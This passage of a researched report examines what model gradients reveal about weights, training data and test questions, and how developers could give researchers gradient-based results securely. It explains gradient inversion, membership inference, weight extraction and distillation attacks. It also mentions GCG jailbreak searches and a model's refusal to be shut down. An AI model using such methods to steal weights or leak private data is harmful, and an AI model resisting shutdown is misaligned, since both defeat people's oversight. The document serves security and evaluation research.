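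Someone copying the model would need 100,000 input gradients even if every number in them were useful. Real attacks are less efficient. The largest extractions by Zheng and colleagues used about 65 to 120 returned numbers for each weight. At that rate, copying the model would take 6.5 to 12 million input gradients, or 130 to 240 terabytes of data.

Full parameter gradients are so large that moving even one out of the developer's systems would be as conspicuous as moving the weights. But someone copying the model could compress them. For a one-token prompt, the gradient for a 10,000-by-10,000 weight matrix is the outer product of two lists of 10,000 numbers, so the lists are all that person would need to take. The lists from 10,000 such prompts would contain only twice as many numbers as the matrix has weights.

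Random projection reduces the size of each gradient too, but attribution research uses a very large number of them. With the settings in *dattri-LLM*'s speed tests, fewer than 10,000 projected gradients would contain as many numbers as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has weights. An attribution study that scores millions of texts passes that threshold early, though having that many numbers doesn't mean that anyone could solve for the weights.

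### How close attacks are to a frontier model

| Target | Weights recovered | What the attacker used |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier (2020) | About 100,000, all of them | Exact outputs for chosen inputs |
| OpenAI's babbage (2024) | The final layer, up to an unknown matrix | Log-probabilities from an API |
| One transformer block with random weights (2026) | About 1 million, all of them | Exact control of the block's input and its output vectors |

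A trillion-parameter model has a million times as many weights as that transformer block, and its layers are harder to separate. In a two-layer ReLU network, a jump in the input gradient is the contribution of a single hidden unit. In a deeper network, a middle-layer unit affects the input gradient through every earlier layer, so the jump combines that unit's weights with many others, which the copier has to know already or recover at the same time. Modern alternatives to ReLU are also smooth, so the gradient changes everywhere and may have no clear jumps.

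Text inputs also prevent the search for boundaries, because a user who can send only tokens can't test a point halfway between "cat" and "dog". The halving method would be possible again if a service let researchers supply their own embeddings, as some attacks on images and activations would require.

These obstacles make it unlikely that a user could recover a frontier model's weights from input gradients on ordinary prompts. Full parameter gradients avoid several of these obstacles because they give separate information about each layer. There is too little evidence to estimate how many parameter gradients someone would need to copy a model, and a developer could reasonably consider them almost as sensitive as the weights.

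### Copying a model by training on its answers

Someone who wants a similar model, rather than the exact weights, doesn't need gradients from the original. They can collect its answers to many prompts and train their own model to give similar ones, which is known as distillation. This training uses the new model's gradients, which they can compute themselves.

Distillation has worked on language models for years. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes Model Leeching, an attack that trained a smaller model to imitate ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo on a particular task. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) cites work that achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5 with few resources. The prompts don't always have to be sensible, since *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reports that researchers copied text classifiers using random inputs. Distillation is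 hard to recognise because each query can look like ordinary use, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) looks for patterns across many queries.

Gradients might make distillation more efficient. An input gradient for a 1,000-token prompt contains about 10,000 times as much data as an answer of the same length, and Milli and colleagues showed that a copy can learn from both gradients and outputs. But their original model and its copy took the same pixels as input, so their gradients were comparable. Two language models usually have different embeddings, so the numbers in one model's gradient don't correspond to those in the other's. Someone copying a language model would first have to recover the original's embeddings, or else reduce each gradient to one score per token, which discards most of the extra data.

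In 2024, Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing weights through an API was a greater threat than distillation. Distillation is the more practical way to copy only a model's behaviour, and any customer who can send enough queries can do it. 5,000 input gradients from the trillion-parameter model would contain about 5% as many numbers as the model has weights, which is too few to reconstruct it. A researcher could probably learn more about building a competing model from a few million of its answers than from those gradients.

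## What gradients leak about training data and test data

Gradients can expose data as well as the model. Someone who receives a gradient may be able to reconstruct the example it was computed from. Someone who already has a document can use gradients to test whether the developer trained on it. Attribution tools can disclose training examples without any attack, because they are built to return those examples. Researchers who request gradients also risk exposing their own data, because they have to send confidential test questions to the developer.

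### Reconstructing an example from its gradient

Researchers call the first kind of leak gradient inversion, and in the simplest case it takes one division. A unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and then adds a constant called a bias. If the "error" is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output, the chain rule gives:

weight gradient = error × input

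bias gradient = error

Suppose the input is (3, 5) and the error is 2. The weight gradient is then (6, 10) and the bias gradient is 2. Someone who sees only the gradients can divide the first by the second to recover (3, 5). Without a bias, they can still work out the ratio of the two inputs, 3 to 5, from the weight gradient.

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that the input to any fully connected layer, where every unit receives every input, can be recovered in this way regardless of the rest of the network, as long as at least one unit has a non-zero error. The recovered input is the private example itself if the layer is the first in the network, and a list of activations if it is deeper.

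The gradients of a language model's embedding layer and final layer reveal information even more directly. In the embedding layer, only the embeddings of tokens in the text receive a gradient. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) points out that this shows which words occurred, though not their order. The final layer's gradient reveals the correct answer, because each possible answer's row is the activations multiplied by a number that is negative only for the correct one. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that this always works for a single example with the usual cross-entropy loss.

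Averaging gradients over a batch mixes the inputs together. Suppose a second example has the input (7, 1) and also an error of 2, so its weight gradient is (14, 2). The average weight gradient is (10, 6) and the average bias gradient is 2. Dividing the first by the second gives (5, 3), which is halfway between the two inputs. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) notes that dividing a batch's gradients gives an attacker only a combination of the inputs like this one. But a large network has thousands of units that weight the examples differently, so the attacker has many combinations to work with.

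### How far attacks on text have come

Most research on inversion concerns federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together. Hospitals, for example, might keep their patients' records and send only gradients to a central server. Zhu, Liu and Han showed that the server could recover the data from the gradients. Their attack starts with a random input and answer, computes the gradient these produce, and adjusts both until the gradient matches the real one. It recovered small images almost exactly, and sentences from the gradients of BERT, an early language model, with only a few words wrong.

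Those experiments used models with random, untrained weights. Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from trained networks, including several from a batch of 100. How much they could recover depended heavily on the picture, and for one of a black swan it was almost nothing.

Text is harder to recover because an attacker can't adjust a word by a small amount. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) alternates between adjusting embeddings and rearranging words, and uses a second language model to favour natural sentences. For example, if the attack has found "nice weather is", moving one word would hardly change the match with the gradient but would make the text much more plausible. LAMP was the first attack to recover text from batches of more than one example.

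*DAGER* (2024) replaced this search with a process of elimination. The gradient of an attention weight matrix adds up each token's input multiplied by its errors, so every column is a mixture of the embeddings of the tokens in the batch. Suppose each embedding has three numbers and the batch contains two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In any mixture of these, the third number is the sum of the first two. The attacker finds this pattern in the gradient and tests every token in the vocabulary against it. A token with the embedding (1, 1, 0) fails, so it wasn't in the batch. DAGER then uses the second layer's gradient in the same way to put the remaining tokens in order.

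A third token could remove the pattern, because a mixture of three embeddings can be any list of three numbers. DAGER therefore needs the batch to contain fewer tokens than there are numbers in an embedding. An embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so larger models can leak more. With 128 short sentences in a batch, DAGER scored at least 98 out of 100 for word recovery on Llama 2 but at most 30 on GPT-2.

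*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) improved the attack on batches of long texts. The method drafts many candidate texts, computes the gradient of each, and picks the few whose gradients best add up to the observed one. The table gives scores on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. A score of 100 means the attack recovered every word in the right order.

| Text | Batch size | LAMP | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
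| Short sentences | 4 | 10.6 | 92.9 | 96.3 |
| | 16 | 1.4 | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| Film reviews | 4 | 1.2 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| | 16 | 0.1 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

DAGER's test is also fragile, because rounding or added noise disturbs the pattern it checks for. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for embeddings that nearly fit the pattern. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with gradients stored at the 16-bit precision common in training, TIGER scored 94.5 and DAGER scored zero. With added noise too weak to harm training, TIGER still scored 71 on single texts of 16 tokens, but only 19 on batches of eight.

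LoRA gradients contain less information, so DAGER can recover a text from them only if the text has no more tokens than the adapter's rank, which is usually between 1 and 64. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) avoids this limit by having the server send out a tampered model whose gradients reveal the user's tokens. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks image models fine-tuned with LoRA, and gets better reconstructions when the shared gradients include those for the position of each part of the image.

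### When inversion matters to an outside researcher

A researcher who sends a developer a prompt and gets back the gradient could at best invert it to recover the prompt they sent. Inversion is a threat only when the gradient comes from data that the recipient doesn't already have.

Attribution is the main case in which gradient access could leak data, since it uses the gradients of the developer's training examples. If the developer released a separate gradient for each example, each would come from a batch of one, the easiest kind to invert. An average over thousands of examples, such as the curvature statistics for EK-FAC, would be much harder to invert.

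*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) points out that inversion attacks assume full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, which an outside researcher would lack for a closed model. This is only partial protection, because anyone who knows the order of the vocabulary can tell from the embedding layer's gradient which tokens occurred, and full parameter gradients may reveal the weights as well.

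Shortened gradients, such as those LoGra stores, should leak less. LoGra reduces each layer's input activations to 64 numbers, so DAGER's test should fail on texts longer than about 64 tokens, for the same reason it fails with low-rank adapters. Someone who knew the embeddings and the projection matrix might still recover shorter texts. These are untested predictions from the arithmetic, since the attacks above used full gradients or LoRA gradients.

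### Testing whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference is a narrower task, because the person running the test already has the document and only wants to know whether the model trained on it. Gradients can help because training on an example usually shrinks that example's gradient. In the two-parameter model from the first section, the training step shrank the gradient from (−4, −24) to about (−1.5, −6.1) by bringing the model's answer closer to the correct one. A small gradient isn't proof, however, since an easy text can have one even if the model never trained on it.

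In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at how the gradient's values were distributed as well as its size. They attached a new LoRA adapter to a language model, computed its gradient for one text at a time, and described each matrix in the gradient by eight numbers, including the average size of the entries, the position of the largest ones, and the share of the total those accounted for. They then trained a small classifier on these numbers to separate texts the model had been trained on from other texts. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random other text, which is 0.5 for guessing.

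On four benchmarks and five models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, the classifier scored 0.90 to 0.99. Tests based on token probabilities never scored above 0.83. But a method that fine-tunes the model and measures the drop in loss on each text scored 0.89 to 0.98. A customer of a fine-tuning service that reports losses could run that test without seeing a gradient.

The highest scores may not reflect membership alone. The gradient classifier scored 0.99 for all five models on a benchmark of book excerpts, but a simple test based on the loss scored only 0.22 to 0.29 for three of them. The supposed training texts therefore tended to have a higher loss than the others, the opposite of what training should cause. The two groups of books probably differ in some other way, which a classifier could learn instead of membership.

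### GradAudit on models that read images and text

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, applied a related method, GradAudit, to models that process images with captions. It works in four steps:

1. Collect some examples known to be in the training data and some known not to be.
2. Split each example's gradient matrices into rows and columns, and average these over the known training examples.
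3. Keep the rows and columns in which training examples resemble that average more than other examples do.
4. Score a new example by how closely its gradient matches the average in direction on the rows and columns that remain.

The researchers compared GradAudit with nine methods that use only the model's outputs and with GradNorm, an earlier gradient method. Each test used 1,000 examples from the training data and 1,000 that were not in it. The table shows AUROC as a percentage. The last column shows the share of training examples that GradAudit identified when it wrongly flagged 5% of the others.

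| Model and stage of training | Best output method | GradNorm | GradAudit | Found at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, pretraining | 60.9 | 50.5 | 66.5 | 23.8% |
| PubmedCLIP, pretraining | 61.6 | 52.7 | 81.0 | 26.3% |
| BLIP-ITM, pretraining | 55.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 | 49.2% |
| LLaVA-Med, pretraining | 63.9 | 43.2 | 66.1 | 13.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2, pretraining | 51.3 | 50.4 | 63.7 | 21.5% |
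| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuning on medical images | 58.8 | 77.8 | 80.1 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuning on fashion images | 90.9 | 78.8 | 92.7 | 66.8% |

GradAudit came first every time, but its advantage varied a lot. On the fashion images, the plain loss did almost as well. The best pretraining result came from BLIP-ITM, which has only 200 million parameters. GradAudit scored about 65 on LLaVA-Med and MiniGPT-v2, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters and are the most like a frontier model of those tested. For BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med, the non-training examples came from a different dataset than the training examples, so a method could score well partly by telling the datasets apart.

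GradAudit detected which images and captions were paired in training, not just which images were familiar. On BLIP-ITM, it distinguished training pairs from the same images with shuffled captions, with an AUROC of 85.5. A rights holder might need to show that a model was trained on such pairs, for example a hospital's scans and their written reports.

Scores in the 60s are of little use for accusing a developer of training on a particular work. Suppose a photographers' association checks 10,000 pictures, of which MiniGPT-v2's developers had used 100. At the rates in the table, GradAudit would correctly flag about 22 pictures and wrongly flag 495. Zhu, Tang and colleagues also estimated that 56 to 91% of 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films had been in the training data of three models. Nobody outside the developers knows the true figures, and the estimate is weak evidence. The researchers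 had no frames they knew to be unused, so they calibrated it with mismatched captions, but a model may respond differently to a mismatched caption whether or not it trained on the picture.

### What gradients add to tests that use only outputs

Theorists disagree about whether gradients should help. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) derived the best possible membership test under a few assumptions about how training distributes the parameters. That test depends only on the loss, so seeing inside the model gives no advantage. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) showed that this doesn't hold for stochastic gradient descent, where the best test requires the parameters. The test it proposes uses the inverse Hessian, as influence functions do.

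Outsiders can already learn a good deal about training data from a model's text alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that a test using only a model's written answers matched or beat leading white-box tests, though newer models such as GPT-4o resisted it better. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, tested GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku through their text outputs. On average, they identified 42% of training texts with a 5% false alarm rate. These figures can't be compared directly with GradAudit's because the data differ, but they show that withholding gradients does not prevent membership inference. Gradient access would probably make it more accurate, but nobody has measured by how much on a frontier model.

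### The same test for an auditor and an intruder

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on scans from patients with a particular disease. A patient who never agreed to this could use membership inference to show that the hospital had used their scan. An insurer with a copy of the same scan could run the same test and learn that the patient has the disease. Both would submit the scan, request its gradient and compare it with those of known training examples. Suri and colleagues conclude that both auditors and attackers may benefit from access to model parameters.

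A developer therefore can't restrict the test to auditors by changing the mathematics, so it has to decide who may run the test and on which documents. Zhu, Tang and colleagues intend GradAudit for internal audits, regulators and courts, which can establish a right to run it. GradAudit needs confirmed training examples, but this is only a weak obstacle to intruders, who could try public sources that most developers use, such as Wikipedia.

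### Attribution tools that return training examples

An attribution tool can disclose much more than a membership test because its user doesn't need to have the document already. When Grosse and colleagues traced a model's refusal to be shut down to its training data, they got a ranked list of passages, including the story about the lonely computer. If a developer offered the same service for a closed model, each search would reveal pieces of its private training data, even if users never saw a gradient.

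A user could also choose queries to extract particular material. A query that begins with a person's name and the words "was admitted to hospital with" would tend to return documents about that person's health. If each search returned ten passages of 512 tokens, a thousand searches could return about 5 million tokens. For hazardous subjects, the ranking itself could be dangerous. Quirke and colleagues found the tokens that contributed most to a model's performance on a biosecurity test, and someone with bad intentions could use such a list to decide what to read.

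This kind of disclosure is also the most useful to a copyright auditor. A returned passage proves that the developer had the text, whereas GradAudit gives only a probability. The developer may still have had a text that isn't returned, because the tool may have ranked it too low. Many safety questions don't require the passages. Averages for kinds of text, like those Matlin and colleagues reported, would reveal far less about any one person or publisher.

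### The tester's own secrets

Test questions lose their value once the developer trains on them, because a high score may then reflect memorized answers rather than ability. Any test on a closed model exposes the questions to some extent, because they pass through the developer's servers. In an ordinary test, the tester can keep the answer key private, but to get the gradient of a loss, the tester must send the correct answer along with the question.

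Adversarial testing also exposes the tester's method. The developer could record every prompt used in a GCG run and the harmful output the tester was aiming for. It could then train the model to resist just those attacks, which would make the model look safer than it is. Some testers already guard their methods closely, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the study by Che and colleagues.

Sending activations instead of text would not hide the questions from the developer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies how to reconstruct a prompt from a model's activations using its weights, tokenizer and embeddings, all of which the developer has. The developer is also in the best position to carry out gradient inversion. If testers ran a model in a sealed facility and the developer checked every gradient before it left, the developer could reconstruct the questions from those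 gradients.

A tester who suspects that a developer trained on the test questions could use membership inference to check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed their method partly to detect such contamination. The check would be most likely to work if the developer had fine-tuned on the questions shortly before release, since GradAudit did better on fine-tuning data than on most pretraining data. But for a closed model, the tester would have to rely on gradients computed by the suspected developer.

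## Ways to provide gradient-based results without releasing the model

Most methods that use gradients need to return only a small result, so the gradients themselves could stay on the developer's servers. To compute one influence score for a trillion-parameter model, for example, the servers would process two gradients of two terabytes each and send the researcher a single number.

| Use | What the servers compute | What must leave | What that reveals |
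|---|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | Parameter gradients of the query and the training examples; curvature statistics | One number per training example, or per kind of text | Which training data matters to the query |
| Attribution patching | Activations on two prompts; gradients at every component | One number per component | How many components the model has, and which ones matter |
| Adversarial search | Input gradients; losses of candidate prompts | The success rate, and the successful prompts if the tester needs them | How weak the safeguards are; the prompts may work on the public model |
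| Fine-tuning with a custom loss | Parameter gradients and updates | Log-probabilities; the changed model's answers | What any user of the outputs could learn, and how easily training removes safeguards |

### Working on the developer's premises

The simplest arrangement is for researchers to work at the developer's offices, on its machines and under supervision. They can use any gradient method, including those that no interface supports, and the developer can check whatever they take home. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) favors this over remote evaluation on security grounds. But it considers on-site evaluation infeasible as a general rule for now, because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments may see foreign evaluators as a threat to sovereignty or a cover for espionage. It recommends voluntary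 visits until there are international rules.

Companies' own researchers already study frontier models internally, so the computing is not an obstacle. The main drawback is that testers lose confidentiality, because the developer controls the machines. Few researchers can work this way at once, and their work depends on the developer's continued goodwill.

### Running researchers' code remotely

Researchers can also send their code to the model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe software called NNsight and a publicly funded US computing service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), that runs it:

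1. The researcher writes code that reads or changes values inside the model, computes gradients if needed, and marks the results to keep.
2. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations, called an intervention graph, and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF's servers insert these operations into the model's own computation and run it.
4. The servers send back only the marked results.

A researcher could run attribution patching this way and receive only the estimated effects. The available models include Llama 3.1 405B, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes the service as free for researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator.

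NDIF hosts only open-weight models, but many researchers lack the hardware to run even these. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then. Just loading a 530-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of GPU memory.

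Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same system for closed models. Anthropic already had a tool, Garçon, that let its own researchers inspect large models remotely. Garçon runs arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NNsight's users instead submit a list of known operations, so they can safely share one copy, and a developer could screen the operations before running them.

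However, NNsight would need stricter rules to protect a closed model. Users can mark any intermediate value for return, and they need an outline of the model's architecture before they can submit a request. Screening is unreliable, because a program could return a thousand weights labelled as scores. A cap on total output works regardless of what the code does. A research team limited to one gigabyte could take at most about 0.05% of the weights of a trillion-parameter model stored in two terabytes. But a gigabyte could hold more than 100 million words of private training data, so the same cap may not protect that data.

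### Training services

Training services let researchers use parameter gradients without receiving them. Tinker, for example, accepts loss functions that its servers never see. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how it splits backpropagation between two computers:

1. Tinker's servers run the model and send the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens to the researcher.
2. The researcher's computer calculates the loss and the rate at which it changes with each log-probability.
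3. The researcher's computer sends those rates back.
4. The servers use them to complete the backward pass and obtain the exact parameter gradient.

Suppose the loss is the sum of the squared log-probabilities, and two tokens have log-probabilities of −0.5 and −2. The loss is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, and its derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are −1 and −4. The researcher sends back only those two derivatives. By the chain rule, the servers can then compute the gradient of the loss by multiplying each derivative by the gradient of its log-probability and adding the results. This takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss and up to three times as long.

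The approach works for very large models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Tinker had added Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Fireworks AI documents the same method for its own training service. A developer offering this method for a closed model would have to release log-probabilities, which Carlini and colleagues used to recover a model's final layer.

A training service could also be used to measure a training example's influence on a query. The researcher would record the query's loss, take one small training step on the example, measure the loss again and restore the earlier parameters. In the two-parameter example used for the dot-product rule, a step on example B with a learning rate of 0.01 lowered the query's loss by about 0.06. Dividing by the learning rate gives roughly the dot product of the two gradients, which is 6. If the service used Adam,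 the measurement would include Adam's rescaling, which the plain dot product leaves out. The method would be slow because each training example needs its own step, so it could work for a few thousand examples but not for a pretraining corpus.

Tinker's interface doesn't support some other methods. Its custom losses depend only on log-probabilities, so a researcher can't define a loss on the model's activations. The service doesn't return input gradients either, which rules out a standard GCG search.

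### Returning scores or shortened gradients

For influence scores, a developer could give researchers either shortened gradients or only the finished scores. If it used random projection to reduce each training example's gradient to 4,096 two-byte numbers, one gradient would take up about 8 kilobytes and a billion would take up about 8 terabytes. That is small enough to store, but four times the size of the trillion-parameter model's weights. The shortened gradients in *dattri-LLM*'s speed tests are larger, and a billion of them from the 7-billion-parameter model would fill 1.6 petabytes.

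Keeping the shortened gradients on the developer's servers and returning scores would be safer. For each query, the servers would compute one new gradient, shorten it and compare it with the stored ones. A billion such comparisons, each over 4,096 numbers, take about 4 trillion multiplications, roughly what a trillion-parameter model needs to process four tokens if it uses every parameter. The scores for one query would fill 2 gigabytes, but most researchers would need only the highest ones.

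However, enough scores can reveal the gradients behind them. Suppose a training example has the secret gradient (2, −1), and a user knows that two queries have the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 3). The scores, here plain dot products, are 2 and −1. The first score gives the first entry of the secret gradient, 2, and the second score then gives the other entry, −1. With 4,096 numbers per gradient, 4,096 sufficiently different queries would be enough. A user who doesn't know the queries' shortened gradients could recover the training gradients only up to an unknown matrix, as in the attack on the final layer.

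A developer could make this harder by limiting queries, rounding scores or releasing only the average score for each kind of text. Averages would be enough for research like that of Matlin and colleagues.

A similar service for attribution patching could return only the most important components and give them arbitrary names. This would hide much of the architecture but make it harder for researchers to compare the results with those from other models. Both kinds of service are still ideas for closed frontier models.

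### Secure enclaves

In all of these arrangements, the developer can see what the researcher is testing. A secure enclave can prevent this. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and a tester can use one without showing each other their secrets:

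1. One party starts the enclave with software that both have agreed on.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of that software. The signing key comes from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip, so the machine's owner can't forge the signature.
3. Each party checks the fingerprint and uploads its weights or prompts only if it is correct.
4. Both parties approve the code that will run. They can hide parts of their own code if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
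5. The enclave runs the code, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The test used GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. The process took 28 minutes, of which transferring the data and running the model took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time setting up and approving the evaluation.

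Google DeepMind then tried the method on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, August 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with safety prompts that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses.

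This design has come closer to use on a frontier model than any other that protects both sides' secrets, but the pilot was limited. It used one Nvidia H100 GPU and returned the model's outputs but no gradients. The weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 25 H100s, and Trask and colleagues leave clusters of enclaves to future work. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster might leak information about the model. Encryption is less of a problem. Nvidia said in 2023 that it reduces speed by less than 5%, though there is no reported measurement from the Gemini pilot.

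The testers also had to trust Google more than the design is supposed to require. They couldn't inspect some of Google's proprietary code, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running. *Double Blind Evals* acknowledges both problems.

An enclave could compute gradients as well as outputs. It controls who can see the data during the computation, but it doesn't limit what the results reveal. If the approved code returns a full gradient, the tester gets all the information in it. The two sides could instead approve code that returns only scores and limits their total size. The developer would then not have to inspect each result and possibly learn the test questions.

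*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using enclaves to produce signed audit results and publishing them in a public registry, so that users can check whether they are talking to a model that passed. The US standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on secure methods for AI evaluation. Homomorphic encryption, an alternative to enclaves, would run the whole computation on encrypted data without special hardware, but Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for modern language models in 2025.

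### Zero-knowledge proofs

A tester who never sees the gradients has to trust that the developer computed the scores correctly and on the right model. Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the need for that trust. They use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

The developer would first publish a fingerprint of the model's weights. It would then return each score with a proof that the agreed formula produces that score from weights with that fingerprint. The tester could check the proof without seeing the weights. This would help in a dispute over whether a developer trained on secret test questions, because the developer could not invent the gradient results. The tester would still need evidence that the fingerprint belongs to the model the public uses.

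Zero-knowledge proofs don't hide the test questions from a developer that runs the computation, and proving a score doesn't reduce what the score reveals about the model. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell cited proposals for proving evaluation results but considered it an open question whether these would scale to leading language models. Proving a gradient would be harder than proving a model's answer, because the proof would have to cover the backward pass too. For an influence score, it would also have to cover the training data.

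### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about any one training example. A method satisfies differential privacy with a parameter ε (epsilon) if adding one example to the dataset, or removing one, changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so the result reveals very little about whether the example was in the dataset.

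To provide differential privacy, a developer can clip each example's contribution to a maximum size and add random noise. Suppose a researcher wants the average influence of 10,000 documents on an answer. If the developer clips every score to between −1 and 1, leaving out one document's score changes the average by at most 0.0001. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, the noise only needs to be about that size, so it barely affects the average. Releasing a single document's score with the same protection would require noise of about 1, as large as the highest possible score. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about kinds of text but is a poor fit for tracing an answer to one document.

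By the same arithmetic, noise obscures a gradient less if it has been shortened to fewer entries. Suppose the developer clips 10,000 gradients to a length of 1, averages them and adds noise of about 0.0001 to each entry. In a gradient with a trillion entries, the noise has a length of about 100, while the average has a length of at most 1. With 4,096 entries, the noise has a length of about 0.006.

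This protection has several limits:

- It covers the release of the scores but not the training of the model. A document also influenced the weights used to compute every score, and noise added afterwards doesn't hide that effect.
- It protects training examples, not the weights.
- It weakens with repetition. If a user asks the same question 100 times and gets fresh noise each time, averaging the answers reduces the noise to a tenth. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of all the answers add up, so the developer has to limit the total.

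### Query budgets and logs

A query budget should count both requests and the amount of data returned, because a request can return a score or a much larger gradient. Users who might pool their results should share one budget. Tlaie and Farrell suggest limiting bandwidth, which slows large thefts much more than ordinary research. At 100 kilobytes a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 230 days to transfer, while a million two-byte scores would take 20 seconds.

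Logs can help the developer notice unusual patterns, such as thousands of slightly different queries that could be used to reconstruct a gradient, but they also record the tester's questions. Some evaluators have relied on promises that the developer would keep no logs, though security staff would want them kept. An enclave could enforce the budget and record only the amount of data returned, so the developer could check for excessive use without reading the prompts.

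Companies already limit and record the use of their ordinary APIs, so these controls need little new technology. Choosing a limit is harder, because nobody knows how many gradient-based results someone would need to copy a frontier model.

### Threats beyond the gradients

Tlaie and Farrell rate threats to remote evaluations on two five-point scales: how capable the attacker must be, and how much the threat depends on intent to harm. An access key accidentally posted online ranks lowest on both scales, and state espionage ranks highest. Many of the threats in between, such as phishing and carelessly stored passwords, would exist even if the service did not use gradients.

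A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reached similar conclusions in work funded by Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and identifies seven categories of risk: model theft, capability reconstruction (learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model), model manipulation, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. It treats the use of a model to cause real-world harm as a possible outcome of these risks.

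Their Access–Risk Matrix rates these risks for eight kinds of access. The table shows the ratings most relevant to gradients, with a dash where the matrix has none.

| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
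| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |

The matrix has no row for gradients, which appear only in the definition of white-box access. It rates what an evaluator can access, not what leaves the developer's systems, so it can't distinguish a researcher who downloads gradients from one who receives only scores computed from them, although the risk of theft is very different. The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, so the medium rating for jailbreaks under "reading internals" doesn't mean that internals are of little use to an attacker.

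Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that include several of the designs above. To guard against model theft, they suggest environments that block exports, enclaves, session logs and background checks. To guard against capability reconstruction, they suggest differential privacy for data, interfaces restricted to the evaluation task, and reviews of query patterns. They also recommend login credentials that expire automatically. They assign all the technical controls to developers, and most of the procedural and contractual ones to developers and evaluators jointly.

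Copies of a model given to researchers can leak. In February 2023, Meta distributed LLaMA to approved researchers, and its weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If researchers instead used a service that kept the weights on the developer's servers, they would have no copy to leak. Someone who stole a researcher's password could still use the service, but could extract no more data than that researcher's limit allowed.

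## Who has deep access now, and how strong the case for gradients is

Researchers already use several of these designs on open-weight models. Whether outsiders can use them on closed models depends mainly on what the law requires and what developers agree to. European rules mention gradients, but evaluators whose access terms are public have usually received much less than gradient access.

### The EU Code of Practice

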